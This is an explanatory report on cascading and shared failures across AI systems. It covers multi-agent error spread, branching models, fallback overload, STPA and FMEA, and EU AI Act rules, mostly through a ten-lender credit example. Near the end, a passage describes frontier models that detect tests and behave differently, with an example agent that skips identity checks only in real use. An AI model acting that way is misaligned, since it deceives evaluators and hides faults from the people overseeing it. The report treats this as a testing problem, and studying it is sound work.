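Huang and colleagues tested only two systems for each arrangement, and these also differed in other ways, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. They also tried adding an agent to inspect messages and instructing the other agents to challenge what they received. They tested this combination on two of the more vulnerable systems, where it recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

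Central checking also helped in a larger experiment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements of agents. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked them first. But on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another, every group of agents did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. For such tasks, having fewer links between agents may be safer than adding more checks.

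An error that reaches all the agents in a system does much more harm than an error in one of them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this on questions that required combining facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, debates and groups that vote. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when they gave false information to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when they put it in the input all the agents shared.

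Of the three models, the one that was most accurate before the errors still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared a false input. Voting offers little protection because all the voters have read the same false input. This is a common-cause failure inside a multi-agent system, much like ten lenders buying the same faulty credit records.

A checking agent can make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A checker is more useful if it can consult the original evidence. In the chains that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies, for example, every agent receives the original prompt and the earlier agents' outputs.

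A chain of agents may recover without repairs to every agent. Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents' functions, which cut the system's accuracy from 32% to about 17%. They then restored the original instructions of one agent that their method had selected, and accuracy rose to about 31%.

These experiments ran real AI systems on test tasks, and Huang's and Yu's teams both planted the faults themselves. The results show which arrangements better limit the spread of an error, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

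### How far a cascade spreads

A simple branching rule describes how large a cascade becomes on average. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

One initial failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until no systems are left to affect. With only ten lenders, the total can't exceed ten, so the rule overstates the largest cascades in a small market.

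Suppose each system sends its output to three others, and each of those has a 30% chance of failing when the output is wrong. Each failure then causes an average of 0.9 more (R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9), and the expected total, including the first failure, is 10. A check that catches two-thirds of the wrong outputs lowers R to 0.3 and the expected total to about 1.4. A small reduction in R prevents the most failures when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 only reduces the total from 2 to about 1.7.

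Cascades vary widely in size around their average. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random events, with a mean of R = 0.9, then 41% of cascades end with the first failure, but a few very large ones bring the average up to 10 failures. An organisation that has seen only several small incidents could easily conclude that failures don't spread.

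R can also rise in a crisis. An underwriter who normally catches most wrong scores will catch a smaller share of them when handling five times as many cases, so the same network may have an R of 0.5 in an ordinary year and 0.9 in a recession.

The branching rule does not count common-cause failures. If a flaw in the shared model stops all ten lenders, none of them has caused another to fail, so R is zero. An analyst therefore needs both calculations. Estimating R also requires tracing how systems depend on each other. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the usual method of combining the failure rates of separate parts works poorly for neural networks.

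### Systems that react to each other

Automated systems can also cause problems by responding to each other's actions, even if they never exchange messages. Suppose a borrower has a credit card with a €1,000 limit from each of the ten lenders. Four cards are fully used and six are unused, so the borrower owes 40% of the total limit. Each lender's system closes an unused card if this share rises above 43%.

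One lender then leaves the card business and closes the borrower's unused card. The borrower now owes €4,000 against a total limit of €9,000, or 44%. The other five lenders with unused cards close them too, and the share reaches 100%. The borrower looks desperate for credit without having borrowed or spent anything more. The cascade started with an ordinary business decision and spread between lenders through a shared signal, the percentage of credit used.

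Different thresholds across the lenders could have stopped the failure from spreading. If one of the five had used a threshold of 43% and the others 55%, only the first would have closed its card. The share would then have risen to 50%, still below the others' threshold. A waiting period could also help by giving a person time to notice that several lenders were reacting to each other.

The AWS outage began with a similar interaction, though between conventional programs. AWS uses several copies of a program to update the list of addresses through which other systems reach DynamoDB. One copy checked at the start that its list was the newer one, but it ran so slowly that this was no longer true when it finished, and it replaced a new list with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, leaving DynamoDB with no address. The automation could not repair the damage,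 so engineers had to do it by hand.

Testing either copy alone would not have revealed the problem, because it depended on the timing of both. Automated trading has produced the best-known cascades of this type, and financial supervisors have the most experience with them.

### Overloaded people and fallbacks

When a system fails, its work goes to people or to another system, which can then become overloaded. Suppose all ten lenders have hired the same outside firm to review applications if the credit model goes down. Each lender receives about 50 applications per working day, and the firm can review 100. Every lender's assessor can correctly record that the backup has twice the capacity the lender needs, but if the model fails for all ten lenders at once, the firm will receive about 500 applications a day.

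If the shared model fails, the firm can process only 100 of the 500 applications it receives each day, so the backlog grows by 400 a day. After a five-day outage, 2,000 people are waiting. Even if the repaired model handles every new application, the firm needs another 20 working days to clear the backlog. Applicants who give up waiting and apply again will add to the work.

When one AI provider fails, customers switching to a second provider can overload it. If five lenders use one provider, five use another and each provider has capacity for six, each can take on only one of the other's customers. If all five switched at once, the second provider could fail too, so a backup contract is much more useful if it reserves capacity for emergencies.

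Retries prolonged the AWS outage. After engineers restored DynamoDB, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to a huge number of them. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue, until the system could make no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after DynamoDB had recovered, engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had reconnected to all the servers.

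AWS also has an automatic safeguard that takes traffic-distributing equipment out of service if it fails a health check. During the recovery, delays in setting up the network made some healthy equipment fail these checks, and the safeguard removed it. This left some customers with too little capacity until engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity the safeguard can remove at once.

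There is less evidence that AI systems themselves cause overload. The hospital that paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 is a partial example. Its nurses were receiving too many alerts, but the problem did not spread to other hospitals' systems.

AI could also make it harder to know when to use a fallback. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account information began returning invalid answers, and the centre blocked legitimate users. Engineers had designed the centre to bypass that program if its responses failed, but not if it returned wrong information. A faulty credit model will usually keep producing scores, so a fallback triggered only when the model stops responding may never start.

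## Anticipating failures before deployment

Before any outage, the ten lenders could have worked out from a list of their shared review firm's customers that the firm was too small. It can replace the model at no more than two lenders. Assessors have methods for finding such problems in advance and for judging how well a model will perform in new conditions.

### Stating where a model should work

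Khlaaf wants assessors to judge hazards against an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system should behave properly, and to work out how the system might end up outside it. For the credit model, the provider might specify that:

- between 15% and 30% of applicants fall in the high-risk band
- interest rates have moved by less than two percentage points in six months
- borrowers cannot pause payments without a mark on their record
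- underwriters have at least ten minutes for each doubtful case.

A lender can check all of these conditions today, while defaults take a year to appear. If a jump in interest rates doubles the default rate, the PSI may stay at 0, but the lender knows at once that it has left the domain. The list can't fully replace ground truth, because defaults could also double after a large local employer closes, and none of these conditions would reveal that.

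Tamponi and colleagues suggest choosing the conditions based on the system's use, its data and the type of model. The planned European standards on robustness are less detailed, so the provider decides what to include. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors who want to show that a system is safe may define a context narrower than the one it will face, which leaves risks out of the assessment without removing them. The credit provider could rule out recessions, for example, but people will still apply for loans during one. Lenders therefore also need instructions for what to do outside the domain, such as lending less until underwriters can review every application.

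### Testing on other years and other lenders

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of records kept out of training. The sample comes from the same years and lenders as the training data, so developers learn little about how the model will perform elsewhere. Holding back all the records from one year or one lender is a stricter test.

Suppose the provider has ten years of loans, with the same number in each year. The low-risk band's default rate was 2% in nine of those years and 4% in a recession. With a random split, the model predicts a rate of about 2.2% and the test loans default at about the same rate, so the model looks accurate. If the provider trains on the nine ordinary years and tests on the recession, the model predicts 2% when the true rate is 4%.

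The provider can repeat this test for each year, and then for each lender to estimate how the model would perform at an eleventh lender. To imitate real use, the provider should train the model only on years before the test year, as Vela and colleagues did in their simulated deployments. Otherwise the model learns from events that nobody could have known at the time.

The weakness is that the records contain few crises. A hundred thousand loans from one recession describe that recession precisely, but they are still only one example of a recession. The provider also can't hold back a kind of crisis for testing if its data don't contain one.

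### Training for the worst nearby case

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training a model for conditions that differ from its data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on past cases, where "loss" means some measure of error. In the robust version, the developer chooses the model settings θ that give

min over θ of [ max over Q of E_Q(loss of θ) ], where D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here P is the distribution of the training data, Q is any other distribution, D measures the distance between them, and ρ is the largest distance the developer wants to allow. E_Q is the expected loss if real-world data follow Q. In effect, the developer finds the allowed Q that gives each candidate model its highest expected loss, then picks the model for which that loss is lowest.

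Suppose the provider has two versions of the credit model and measures loss as the average error in the estimated default rate, in percentage points.

| | Error, low-risk band | Error, high-risk band | Average at 80/20 | Average at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Version B | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

Ordinary training favours version A, which has the lower error on the lenders' current applicants. If the provider allows for up to 20% of applicants moving from one band to the other, the worst case for both versions is a 60/40 mix, where version B has the lower error. While the mix stays at 80/20, version B's error is 0.12 points higher than version A's.

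The hard part is choosing D and ρ. A common choice for D is total variation, the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Moving from 80/20 to 60/40 is a distance of 20%. Doubling the default rates is a distance of only 4%, because four more applicants in every hundred default, yet it does the lenders more damage. A developer who set ρ at 20% for inputs and outcomes together would also be preparing for 24% of applicants to default, and a lender using that model might make very few loans. It makes more sense to set separate limits for the mix and for the default rates. Someone still has to decide how severe a recession to allow for, because the optimisation doesn't determine that.

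### Working back from failure

In a reverse stress test, an analyst starts with a damaging outcome and looks for the conditions that would cause it, rather than picking a severe scenario and calculating the damage, as in an ordinary stress test.

Suppose a lender that lends to both bands fails when 7% of its loans default, because its interest income can't cover more than that. Let h be the share of applicants in the high-risk band, and let m be the number by which default rates in both bands are multiplied. The overall default rate is

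m × [0.02 × (1 − h) + 0.12 × h] = m(0.02 + 0.10h)

The lender therefore fails when m reaches 0.07 / (0.02 + 0.10h).

| High-risk share (h) | Lender fails at m = | PSI against the original mix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.054 |
| 40% | 1.17 | 0.196 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.416 |

With the original mix, the lender can survive a rise in default rates of just under 75%. If the high-risk share is 30%, the lender can survive a rise of only about 40%, even though the population stability index (PSI) for that shift is 0.054, which counts as no substantial change. If the high-risk share is 40%, a rise of about 17% is enough to ruin the lender.

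Testing one change at a time would miss this failure. The lender survives either a move to a 60/40 mix or a 50% rise in default rates, because each brings the overall default rate to 6%, but the two together bring it to 9%.

The analyst then looks for events that could cause a failing combination, such as a recession in which a rival bank tightens its rules. The result also suggests capping the high-risk share, which must stay below 26.7% for the lender to survive a 50% rise in default rates. The lender can do this stress test by hand, without knowing how likely the recession is.

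The analyst's findings depend on how they define failure. The lender could stay below 26.7% by refusing more people in the high-risk band. If all ten lenders did so, each would look safer, but many people who would have repaid could not borrow anywhere. An assessor under the AI Act should run a second test that starts from that outcome.

### Breaking a system into parts

The reverse stress test works because one short formula connects the causes to the failure. In a cascade, the analyst first has to find the connection, and four methods can help.

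| Method | Starts from | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each part or step | A list of steps, and scores from people who know them | A ranked list of possible failures |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Its possible causes and their probabilities | Combinations of causes, and an overall probability |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Losses that people want to prevent | A diagram of who controls what, and what they can see | Unsafe actions, and rules to prevent them |
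| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | The system's abilities and surroundings | Test results, expert judgement and stated assumptions | Bands of likelihood and severity |

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the steps of a process and the ways each could go wrong. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and then multiplies the scores:

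risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A sample analysis in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* treats an AI system as one step in a clinic's work. A wrong prediction gets a risk score of 240 (8 × 3 × 10), the highest in the table, when the cause is a model that is not robust, but only 5 (5 × 1 × 1) when the cause is a hardware fault, because such faults are rare and staff would notice.

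The method suits a process whose steps fail separately. If one of the ten lenders scored a model outage, it might give 4 for severity because it has a backup, 3 for occurrence and 1 for detection. The product of these scores, 12, would put the outage near the bottom of the list, although the same outage at all ten lenders would overwhelm the review firm.

In a fault tree, the engineer puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. At an AND gate all the causes must occur, and at an OR gate one is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the results are

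AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose the top event is that nobody can process a lender's applications, which requires both the model and the review firm to fail. If the model fails in 5% of years and the firm is unavailable 2% of the time, the AND gate gives 0.1%. But half of the model's failures come from the shared flaw, which sends all ten lenders to the firm at once and is certain to overload it. The true figure is therefore about 2.55% (2.5% + 2.5% × 2%), about 25 times higher. An engineer who knows about the shared flaw can add it to the tree as a common cause, but will get 0.1% if they know only about a single lender.

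Khlaaf has a more basic objection to using either method on AI. Engineers developed both for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning a flaw remains until somebody changes the design. A pump may fail in 5% of years because it wears out, but a credit model doesn't wear out, and its "5%" depends on how often it receives cases it gets wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues add that advanced AI systems can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram.

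### Applying STPA to the ten lenders

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) rests on a different view of accidents, which the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In this view, many accidents happen because a person, organisation or program fails to control a process properly, even if every part works. This controller acts on the process and uses feedback to judge what state the process is in. If that judgement is wrong, an action that seems sensible can cause an accident.

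In a training course on the method, Thomas (2024) gives an example of how a spacecraft can crash without any part breaking. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer wrongly registers a landing and switches off the thrusters.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the credit market, the losses could be that people who would repay cannot borrow, and that lenders lose more money than they can afford. One hazard is that all ten lenders use outdated default rates. Another is that applications arrive faster than anyone can decide on them.

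The analyst then draws a diagram of control and feedback. The provider controls the model, each lender controls how it uses the score, and underwriters can overrule the score in doubtful cases. Lenders report defaults to the provider a year late. The diagram has no arrows between lenders.

The next step is to consider the four ways each action could be unsafe: the controller doesn't act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

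| Controller and action | How it becomes unsafe | What the controller cannot see | Possible safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider corrects the default rates | Too late, after a year of bad loans | Defaults on recent loans | Review the rates whenever interest rates jump |
| Lender stops using the score | It does not act, although default rates have doubled | Missed payments at the other nine lenders | Pool figures on early missed payments |
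| Lender sends applications to the review firm | More than two lenders do it at once | How many others are doing the same | Reserve capacity for each lender |
| Underwriter checks a doubtful score | The check ends too soon because of the backlog | Which scores are most likely to be wrong | Set a minimum review time and limit new applications |

In the last step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might happen. In one, interest rates jump and default rates double. Each lender sees the usual 80/20 mix and the usual 4% default rate on year-old loans in its own records, and carries on. The model is working as trained, and the lenders are following its instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that AI systems can each operate exactly as trained and still create hazards.

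This analysis works only because it covers all ten lenders. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that analysts draw the boundary of a system around what somebody can control. A builder, for example, can put a fence on the roof under repair but not on the neighbour's. A lender that followed this rule would leave the other nine out of its diagram, which would then not explain two of the four rows in the table. A supervisor or the provider would be better placed to draw a diagram of all ten.

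### Estimating probabilities in bands

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment in spaceflight and nuclear power for decades. In a nuclear plant, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. AI has much less failure history, so Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

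The assessor starts with the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its inputs and connections, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor imagines one of these at its highest plausible level, holds the others constant and asks what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from mistakes and harm from a system that does its job well. The assessor then traces each path from the system to the people it could hurt, using results from tests and earlier assessments. The output is a report card of likelihood and severity, with a record of the assumptions behind it.

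For the ten lenders, an assessor might put the chance of a serious shared flaw at between 1% and 10% a year, and the number of people wrongly refused as a result at between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected number is then between 10 and 1,000 people a year. This hundredfold range shows how uncertain the assessor is, which a single estimate of 100 would hide.

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth in their framework and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They designed it for general-purpose AI, so many of its categories would be empty for a credit model, which can do only one thing. The part about tracing harm through connected systems would be more useful for such a model.

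### Trials on AI systems

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who handled the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews suggested that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) could bring useful structure to work that was often inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

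A year later, a similar team (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image generator in *Beyond the ML Model*. They interviewed eight experts who built or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They looked separately at preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the finished product. For these three stages, FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe actions.

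Each method produced 47 items, but the equal totals mean little because the same lead author ran all the analyses and the lists were not meant to be complete. The kinds of problem found are more informative. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also exposed problems between teams that an audit of the model alone would miss. The safety staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, and the product team might never see the image filter's results.

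The later study by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin pump that learns its doses, and text-to-image tools. One hazard was that a doctor misreads a sepsis alert, or trusts it too much, and makes the wrong diagnosis. This could happen even if the alert model passed an accuracy check. In all three cases, the analysis also found scenarios directly relevant to temporal failures, in which retraining, an update or wider use changed what a system did faster than people adjusted the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues argue that traditional STPA, which engineers applied to systems with fixed abilities, does not usually consider such scenarios.

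The studies can't show how many hazards the analysts missed, because most of the failures on their lists have not happened. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for an AI tool that plans radiotherapy. Expert teams had already used FMEA on the tool and found 68 possible failures in one type of plan and 290 in the wider process. Staff then searched again with the help of four language models, which generated 190 possible failures, 79 of which were new and made sense.

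Most of the 79 were minor, but three exceeded the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned who was supposed to check the AI's work. The worst was that users might skip their own quality checks because they assumed the software had already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, though they said their own procedures made it less likely. The study had no comparison group, so a fresh team without language models might have found some of the same problems.

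STPA's supporters say it finds more causes of accidents than older methods do. Leveson, who invented the method, reports this result from controlled studies in slides published by INCOSE, a society for systems engineers. But the text-to-image trial, the only direct comparison on AI described here, did not produce longer lists with STPA.

Lack of time is another obstacle. Each analysis in the text-to-image trial took 10 to 12 hours, in addition to the interviews and workshops that came before it. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight, and dropped seven for lack of time.

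### Scenarios nobody thinks of

Critics can fairly object that analysts find only the failures they can imagine. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked this against real events. Two hospital teams had applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed even though they were the most common kind of incident in the records. The sample is small, and hospital staff don't report every incident.

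A more structured method such as STPA might have helped here, because it requires the analyst to consider what happens if a controller doesn't act, as when a dose is missed. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also proposes a formal structure for the scenarios, so that reviewers can look for gaps. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts do the work separately and comparing their lists.

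Language models can widen the search for hazards, as in the radiotherapy trial, but they also introduce new ones. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for safety analysis. The hazards include unlogged model calls, system descriptions that have been tampered with to change the result, and reports released with unresolved errors.

These remedies work best on the parts of the system that the diagram includes. If a lender's analyst has left out the other nine lenders, checking every arrow will not reveal the omission. A reverse stress test partly avoids this problem. The analyst can find out, without first imagining a cause, that a 17% rise in default rates would be fatal to the lender, but they still have to think of the failure itself.

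### Probabilities that people invent

FMEA scores are less exact than they look. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 possible failures. For half of the failures, at least one of the three scores varied between staff by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. The language models in the radiotherapy trial gave the new failures an average risk number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts.

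Multiplying the scores creates further problems. Shebl and colleagues point out that the scales only put things in order, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A mild but frequent failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets the same 192 as a severe but rare one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. They also found no significant correlation between the teams' scores and those in the incident records, although with so few incidents they could have missed a real correlation.

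A provider can look for possible failures without using probabilities, through STPA or a reverse stress test. It can't avoid probabilities altogether, though, because the AI Act defines risk partly by probability, and a company with 47 possible failures has to decide which to fix first.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a better reply, which is to use wide bands and record the reasons for them. An assessor can then check whether the decision changes within the band. If reserving extra capacity at the review firm is worth the money when the chance of a shared flaw is 1% a year, the lenders don't need to argue about whether the chance is 10%. If the extra capacity is worth the money only above 5%, they know which estimate to improve. This method lets an outsider see and dispute the estimates, though it doesn't make them true.

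### From the test to real use

A system can pass its tests and still fail in use because the tests covered too few situations. Wisakanto and colleagues note that benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, give only a lower limit on what an AI system can do. Behaviour that testers fail to provoke may still occur later.

Some frontier models also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to check applicants' identity documents, and the agent skips the check in 5% of real cases. If it detects nine out of ten tests and never skips the check in those, testers will measure a skip rate of 0.5% on average. In 200 tests they should expect one skipped check, and they have a 37% chance of seeing none.

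The credit model can't behave differently during testing, because it receives only the applicant's data and gives the same data the same score. But underwriters who know they are taking part in a trial may check scores more carefully than they would on a busy day, and the provider would then overestimate how many mistakes they will catch after deployment.

A lender can narrow the gap between testing and real use by running a new system on live applications while the old one still makes the decisions. The new system then receives the same documents as in real use and has fewer clues that it is being tested. The lender can also release the system to a few branches first and compare its behaviour there with the test results. Neither step shows much about how the system would behave in a crisis such as a recession if the trial runs in normal economic conditions. To prepare for a crisis, the lender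 still depends on old records and on scenarios its analysts have thought of.

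## Who must assess risks that arise from many systems together

The STPA diagram showed the ten lenders' shared problems because it included all ten lenders, but someone has to be responsible for drawing such a diagram. Whether a rule gives anyone that job depends on its unit of assessment, which is what an assessor must examine. Most AI rules use a model, a system or a company as the unit, and very few use a market or a group of connected systems.

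The unit of assessment limits what an assessor is likely to find. Someone who examines a provider can discover that ten lenders depend on its model, but probably not that all ten have hired the same review firm. To learn that, someone would have to compare the lenders' contracts.

### The legal meaning of systemic risk

The AI Act includes duties on "systemic risk", a term that seems to describe harm from many systems together. Its legal meaning is much narrower. The definition in Article 3(65) covers only general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides the definition into three conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

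- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which consists of the companies that build on, sell and use the model.

The lenders' credit model falls outside the definition because it does only one thing. A flaw in it could prevent thousands of people from borrowing and still not be a systemic risk under the Act. Financial authorities use the same term for threats to the financial system, so a bank supervisor might call this flaw a systemic risk.

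An outage at a leading AI provider is a harder case. The risk hardly seems specific to advanced capabilities, since any popular online service can go down, but the definition also refers to a model's "reach". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which helps interpret the law but creates no duties itself, lists disruption of critical sectors among the possible systemic risks and states that these risks are expected to grow with reach. The European Commission's plain-language explanation also includes less advanced models with equivalent impact.

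The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter took a narrower view. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the definition centers on frontier capability. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

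Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. That flexibility could help the Commission respond to an unforeseen kind of cascade, but it also leaves providers unsure whether they have to study how an outage would affect their customers.

### What providers of the most advanced models must do

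Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, protect them against cyberattacks, and track and report serious incidents. They must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level". This is the Act's widest duty to assess risk, because providers must consider a model's effects across the EU, not just in one customer's product.

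Each provider still assesses only its own model. Suppose three companies each examine the shopping agents that customers build on their models and find them harmless. Article 55 makes no one responsible for studying what happens when the three kinds of agent trade with one another.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with Article 55, but a provider that does not adopt it must show another adequate means of compliance. A provider that signs the Code must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. None of these is a common-cause or cascading failure, though a cyberattack could start a cascade.

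The provider must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code covers cascades in more detail here. The provider must draw on examples that include major accidents and risks to critical sectors and economic security. It also considers whether a risk could set off "chain reactions", how many businesses use the model, and whether the model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. If many banks used one advanced language model to sort payments, its provider would have good reason to ask what a shared error could do. The provider could still leave that error out if it decided the error was not specific to advanced capabilities.

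Early drafts of the Code gave fundamental rights a more central place. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters moved them to a secondary category on the reasoning that the companies using a model should be responsible, because its developer cannot know all the ways they will use it. This reasoning works for a harm that arises in one product, but less well for a failure shared across products, because each company knows only its own.

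Responsibility for interactions between agents is especially unclear. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the Code recognises risks that emerge only when agents interact, even if no single output is harmful, but doesn't explain how to reduce those risks or whether model providers are responsible for them. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) identifies an underlying difficulty, which is that the interactions happen after deployment, but different companies control the models, the design of the agents and their settings. In the earlier example of lenders closing credit cards in response to one another, the lenders chose the thresholds that caused the trouble, and a model provider might not have known them.

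Governments are starting to study this problem. The Australian government funded Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which deals with agents that work across organisations.

### Interactions between high-risk systems

The credit provider has no Article 55 duties, but its model is a high-risk system, so Article 72(2) requires its monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. A recital published by the European Commission extends this analysis to "other devices and software".

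In CERRE's hospital example, this duty gives the provider of the ward alarm a reason to examine the risk scores its system receives from another company. However, Article 72, as published by the European Commission, gives the provider no right to the other company's data, and the provider mostly decides which interactions are relevant. Because monitoring is meant to check each provider's own compliance, the other company, which recalibrated the risk scores, could find that its system complies better than before.

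It is unclear whether the ten lenders' copies of the same model count as "other AI systems". The provider could avoid the question by counting its customers, which it can do more easily than anyone else, but Article 72 doesn't require it to tell one lender about the other nine. Even a broad reading of that phrase would not cover the shared review firm, because its underwriters are people who would become overloaded whether or not the firm used any software.

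CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is narrower in another way. The public part of the draft covers damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A power cut that reaches a hospital clearly qualifies. An outage that delays payments between companies for a day would qualify only if an assessor could find a person whose health, safety or fundamental rights it could affect.

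The draft's mention of other AI systems concerns only misuse, so it doesn't help the ten lenders. A provider could therefore follow the standard carefully without considering the 2,000 applicants who would be waiting after a five-day outage, unless it judged that the delay affected their rights. However, the standard is meant to support the AI Act, and a standard that managed every economic effect of AI would go well beyond the Act's own rules on risk management.

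### What counts as a serious incident

Reports of failures might reveal what assessors missed. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code has similar categories for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers report incidents to the EU's AI Office.

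| Event | Deadline for high-risk systems | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement. For high-risk systems, the two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement" (broadly, one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries).

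The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should interpret these terms. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and includes no final version of this draft.

The word "irreversible" excludes many digital cascades. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include destroyed equipment that is not readily available, financial records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. Engineers restored AWS after about 15 hours, so if a high-risk AI system had caused an identical outage, its provider would not have had to report it under this heading. An energy company might still have to report the disruption under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which covers severe operational disruption whether or not it is reversible.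 But the AI provider would have to report it only if it was irreversible or led to another of the listed harms.

For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", but it gives no minimum number. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. Suppose ten lenders each use a model that wrongly refuses 100 such people. The pattern is easier to report if they all use the same model, because its provider can add up the 1,000 refusals. If each lender uses a different company's model and all the models make the same mistake, each provider sees only 100 refusals.

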